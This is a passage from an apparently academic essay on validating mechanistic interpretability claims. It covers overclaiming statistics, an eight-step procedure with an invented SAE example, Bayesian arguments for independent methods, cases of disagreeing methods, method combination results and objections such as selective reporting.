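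Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 86 matched their method, 76 were one level too strong and 23 were two levels too strong. In total, 53.5% were stronger than their evidence supported, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers.

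These figures depend heavily on how the rater reads a few common words. If phrases such as "the circuit" are read as only naming what the researchers found, the overall rate falls to 47.0%. When Opus 4.5 rated the same claims again with a fixed prompt, the rate was 41.9%. Seven language models agreed only moderately on the wording (a score of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and the researchers had hoped for 0.6). In their closing checklist, Joshi and colleagues treat "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, although "encodes" was rated as counterfactual in the study. They present the result as a measure of how easily readers could misunderstand claims, not as evidence that the findings are wrong.

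### Eight steps and an invented example

Suppose a researcher finds an SAE feature, F, that seems to mark the repeated name in IOI sentences. The steps below follow this claim from first idea to final wording. All the numbers are invented.

1. State the claim and the inputs it covers. The researcher writes: "In English sentences with two names, GPT-2 small uses feature F in layer 6 to avoid answering with the repeated name." The word "uses" makes this a claim about intervention. The researcher also decides that the claim fails on any kind of sentence where removing F lowers the logit difference by less than 0.5.
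2. Explore with one method. F is active at the second "John" in 92% of 200 IOI sentences, but at the same position in only 3% of sentences with three different names. So far, this is an association. The researcher sets aside other sentences for the later steps.
3. Predict what a method with different assumptions should show. Attention patterns don't depend on the SAE. If the claim is right, the name mover heads should attend less to "Mary" in the 8% of sentences where F is inactive. Their average attention to "Mary" is 0.35 in those sentences and 0.60 in the rest.
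4. Intervene. Removing F at the second "John" lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.3, a drop of 1.2.
5. Retest on reworded and unfamiliar inputs. The drop is 1.1 on new templates. It is only 0.2 when the sentence begins "When John and Mary", and 0.1 when letters replace the names.
6. Run a random control. The researcher removes 100 other features, one at a time, chosen at random from those with similar activity. The average drop is 0.1 and the largest is 0.4, so general damage to the model does not explain the effect of F.
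7. Repeat with other defensible settings. Three ways of removing F give drops between 0.8 and 1.6. However, only three of five SAEs trained from different random seeds contain a similar feature.
8. Report failures and narrow the claim. The final version reads: "Removing feature F lowers GPT-2 small's preference for the right name by 0.8 to 1.6 logits in sentences that mention the indirect object first. The effect almost disappears when the subject comes first or when letters replace names. Two of five SAEs had no such feature."

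If the sentences might involve several mechanisms, the researcher can group them before step 2 according to which connections matter for each sentence. An SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model would be a useful second control for step 6.

### What these steps have caught

Wang and colleagues illustrate the third step. Path patching and attention patterns had suggested that the name mover heads copy whatever name they attend to. If so, the heads' weights should turn a name's internal representation into output that favors that name, which neither result had tested directly. The researchers used a name's internal representation to calculate what each head would write if it attended only to that name. The name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

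*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* shows how a convincing result can fail at later steps. The study looked for SAE features that were more active when GPT-2 small got an IOI prompt wrong. The strongest, labelled as a feature for cryptographic keys, had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of prompts with that object, compared with 7.5% of the others. An obvious explanation was that the model confused door keys with encryption keys, which interfered with its choice of name.

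If the feature caused the failures, removing it should have raised accuracy on the "keys" prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The researchers then regenerated the prompts with five random seeds. The model failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts every time, but this feature was the strongest sign of failure in only one of the five runs. They kept the claim that the model fails on these prompts but dropped the claim that this feature explains why. The failures may come from the scoring, which counted any word other than the right name as wrong. The model may have continued with "the", as in "gave the keys to the owner".

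Retesting can also show that a claim is right about the components but wrong about their inputs. On prompts that repeat Mary's name as well as John's, the original IOI circuit outperformed the full model, so it described the model's behavior poorly. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that the mismatch shrank after restoring connections from the extra mentions of Mary (10 connections for one extra mention and 20 for two). The model still used every component of the original circuit.

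For controls, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides formal statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Of six circuits from earlier research, those that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. The seventh step matters even for a circuit that does well on these tests, because Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores depend partly on how researchers overwrite the activations.

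### Why the methods must be able to fail separately

Suppose that 30% of the claims researchers test are true, and that a method gives a positive result for 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 300 are true and 240 of those get a positive result. Another 210 positive results come from the 700 false claims. The probability that a claim with a positive result is true is therefore

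240 / (240 + 210) = 0.53

If a second method has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first method's, it gives a positive result for 80% of the 240 true claims and 30% of the 210 false ones, which leaves 192 true claims and 63 false ones. The probability that a remaining claim is true rises to 192 / 255, or 0.75. If the second method shares all the first one's errors, it gives a positive result for all 450 claims, and the probability stays at 0.53.

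| Evidence | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| One positive result | 0.53 |
| Two positive results, independent errors | 0.75 |
| Two positive results, second method copies the first half the time | 0.61 |
| Two positive results, all errors shared | 0.53 |
| One positive and one negative result, independent errors | 0.25 |
| One positive result from a stricter method (10% of false claims pass) | 0.77 |

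The last row shows that one strict test can provide slightly stronger evidence than two lenient ones. These numbers only illustrate the reasoning, because estimating real error rates requires cases where researchers already know the answer.

Methods can share errors because they use the same prompts. In the "keys" study, a classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failures about as well as one trained on 100 SAE features (AUROC 0.929 and 0.927). Both could probably have done this largely by detecting the word "keys", so their agreement is little evidence of why the model failed. Methods can also share errors because they use the same SAE features. A feature's label, an attribution graph that includes the feature and a steering experiment with it all depend on what one SAE happened to learn.

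Agreement between AI agents that do interpretability research can also mislead, because language models are trained on many of the same papers. Haklay and colleagues found that both Claude and GPT-5 could recall the published IOI circuit, so two AI agents that "rediscover" it may only be recalling it. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about their own pilot study, and treat agreement among its seven language models as a check on consistency rather than accuracy.

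### What to do when methods disagree

When two methods give conflicting results, a researcher should first check that both measure the same quantity, using the same output, prompts, baseline and way of removing a component. If the conflict disappears once these choices match, it came from the settings, and the researcher should report which ones. If the conflict remains, averaging the results or taking a majority vote would hide it, even though it is the most informative part of the result.

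*The Hydra Effect* began with a conflict between two measures of each layer's importance in a seven-billion-parameter model. For the first, the researchers converted the layer's output directly into scores for the next token. For the second, they replaced the output and recorded the change in the model's answer. The second measure should have been at least as large as the first, because replacing a layer's output also disrupts any later layers that rely on it, but it was smaller on most prompts and in most layers. The two measures were also only weakly correlated, except in the late layers.

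Both measurements were sound. The first captures a layer's direct effect on the output, and the second also includes how later layers respond. The researchers measured each layer before and after a replacement and traced the gap between the two measurements to compensation by later layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* quantifies this gap. If an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, other components have made up about 0.3.

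Suppose a gradient method estimates that removing feature F should lower the logit difference by 2.0, but actually removing it lowers the difference by 1.2. The researcher can measure what the later attention heads contribute before and after the removal. If their contribution rises by 0.8, they are compensating for the removal, and any claim about F's effect should mention this. If their contribution doesn't change, the gradient estimate was probably inaccurate for such a large edit.

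When two methods measure the same quantity but disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. The researcher can test both on a network with a known mechanism, or look for a prompt on which they predict different behaviour. If neither test shows which method is wrong, the report should include both results and claim only what both support.

### Does combining methods help?

The history of machine learning offers one argument for studying methods together. Image recognition improved quickly because researchers combined many techniques, such as batch normalisation and residual connections. In 2017 a game-playing system called Rainbow beat its predecessors by combining existing improvements to the same algorithm. Interpretability has similar opportunities, since training techniques that make a model easier to analyse rarely conflict with techniques for analysing it afterwards. Unlike image recognition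 and game playing, however, it usually lacks an agreed score that shows whether a combination works.

Circuit discovery is a partial exception because of the benchmark Mueller and colleagues built. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used it to test combinations of methods on three model-task pairs. They averaged the scores that different methods gave each connection. Three of the four methods were versions of edge attribution patching, which all approximate the same experiment. The fourth, edge pruning, learns through training which connections to keep.

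| Method | Circuit performance (CPR, higher is better) | Distance from the model (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three EAP versions | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning, starting from EAP-IG scores | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging three similar methods did not improve results overall. It helped on both IOI tests but lowered the performance score on multiple-choice questions from 1.15 to 0.79. Adding a different kind of method did help, although edge pruning alone accounted for most of the improvement. The combined circuits were no closer to the full model's behaviour than those from EAP-IG. They performed the task better, but that matters less to someone who wants to know how the model does it.

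#### Using highlighted words to guide written explanations

Methods can also be combined by using one to guide another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis (Sun, 2026), brings together several studies of this approach. Highlighted words are easy to test but don't form a readable explanation, while written explanations are readable but often unfaithful. Using highlights to guide the written explanation is meant to keep it closer to what influenced the answer.

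Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, tried this with two older models, T5 and BART. They trained a model to answer questions and used its attention to find the most important words. They then added a layer that links those words and trained the model to produce both an answer and an explanation. To test the explanations, they inserted random adjectives into the question and counted an explanation as unfaithful if the adjective changed the answer but the new explanation did not mention it. The table shows the share of all examples for which T5 gave an unfaithful explanation.

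| Highlights used as a guide | Does one sentence follow from another? | Which statement defies common sense? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 69.0% |
| Single words | 11.1% | 57.5% |
| Pairs of words | 11.0% | 76.9% |
| Pairs of phrases | 10.1% | 76.4% |

All three kinds of highlight helped on the first task, but only single words helped on the second. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because the second task always begins with the same question, so links between the question and the statements carry little information. The largest improvement in either model was 12.18 percentage points, for BART on the second task, where 58% of examples still had an unfaithful explanation.

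*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), which Sun also co-wrote, applied the idea to a model's uncertainty. The system finds phrases where a claim and the evidence agree or conflict, and directs the model to discuss them in its explanation. To measure faithfulness, the researchers checked whether explanations were more likely to mention an inserted word when that word had changed the model's uncertainty. With the Qwen model, the correlation rose from −0.08 to 0.10 on one dataset and from −0.03 to 0.03 on the other. The paper calls the improvements substantial, but with correlations this low, the explanations still reveal little about what made the model uncertain.

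Twelve people then ranked three explanations of each claim, one from an ordinary prompt and two from versions of the new system. A version of the new system came first for overall quality 68% of the time. Random ranking would produce about 67%, since two of the three explanations came from the new system, yet the paper presents the result as a clear preference. The results for helpfulness (73%) and lack of repetition (76%) are somewhat more encouraging, and the paper reports that both versions also ranked above the ordinary prompt.

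Sun acknowledges that when highlights are incomplete or badly chosen, those flaws carry over into the written explanation. Because the highlights shape the explanation, agreement between the two is not independent support for either. The thesis also warns against relying on one measure of faithfulness. When researchers trained models to do better on one test of their written reasoning, the models often did not improve on other tests, so a better score on the inserted-adjective test might not mean better scores elsewhere.

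### Objections

The procedure takes time and computing power, and a large model with restricted access makes every step harder. Small models often require only modest amounts of both. The main run of the "keys" study, with 300 prompts, took about ten minutes on a laptop. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes software that offers both feature attribution and methods for finding concepts in activations. Attribution usually takes seconds and a small concept analysis takes minutes, while training a large SAE can take hours. Researchers can start with the tests that take the least time and computing power, and stop when a claim fails. They can skip some of the eight steps for an early idea, but need to complete them all for a claim that a developer will use to justify releasing a model.

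Selective reporting is a more serious problem, because more methods give a researcher more chances to find two that agree. Suppose a researcher tries five independent methods with the error rates above and reports any two positive results. A false claim then gets at least two positive results 47% of the time, compared with 9% if the researcher had chosen two methods in advance. The probability that the reported claim is true is only 0.47, lower than after a single positive result from a method chosen beforehand.

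The remedy is to list the methods before using them and report every result. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) is a good example of full reporting. It tested whether models treat a new noun's singular or plural form the same way when they learn it from images as when they learn it from text. Nearly all the comparisons showed no visible difference, but distributed alignment search showed one on the simplest sentences. The paper reports this exception and includes the choice of method as a variable in its statistical analysis.

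Some researchers object that a method only has to show measured success at a defined job, such as detecting dangerous requests. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test justifies a broader conclusion only if the method has picked up something that also matters outside the test. They cite the SAE probes that failed when the text changed.

Both sides have a point, because they are defending different claims. The claim "This probe catches 97% of attacks of this kind" needs good tests on new attacks and harmless requests, not a second interpretation method. Joshi and colleagues even single out the Gemini probe paper as an example of careful wording, because it describes how well the probes perform and makes no claim about what the model represents. A second monitor would still be worth adding if it caught attacks the first missed, which the developer can measure directly. The claim that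 the probe has found the model's representation of harmful intent goes beyond detecting attacks and needs evidence from intervention.
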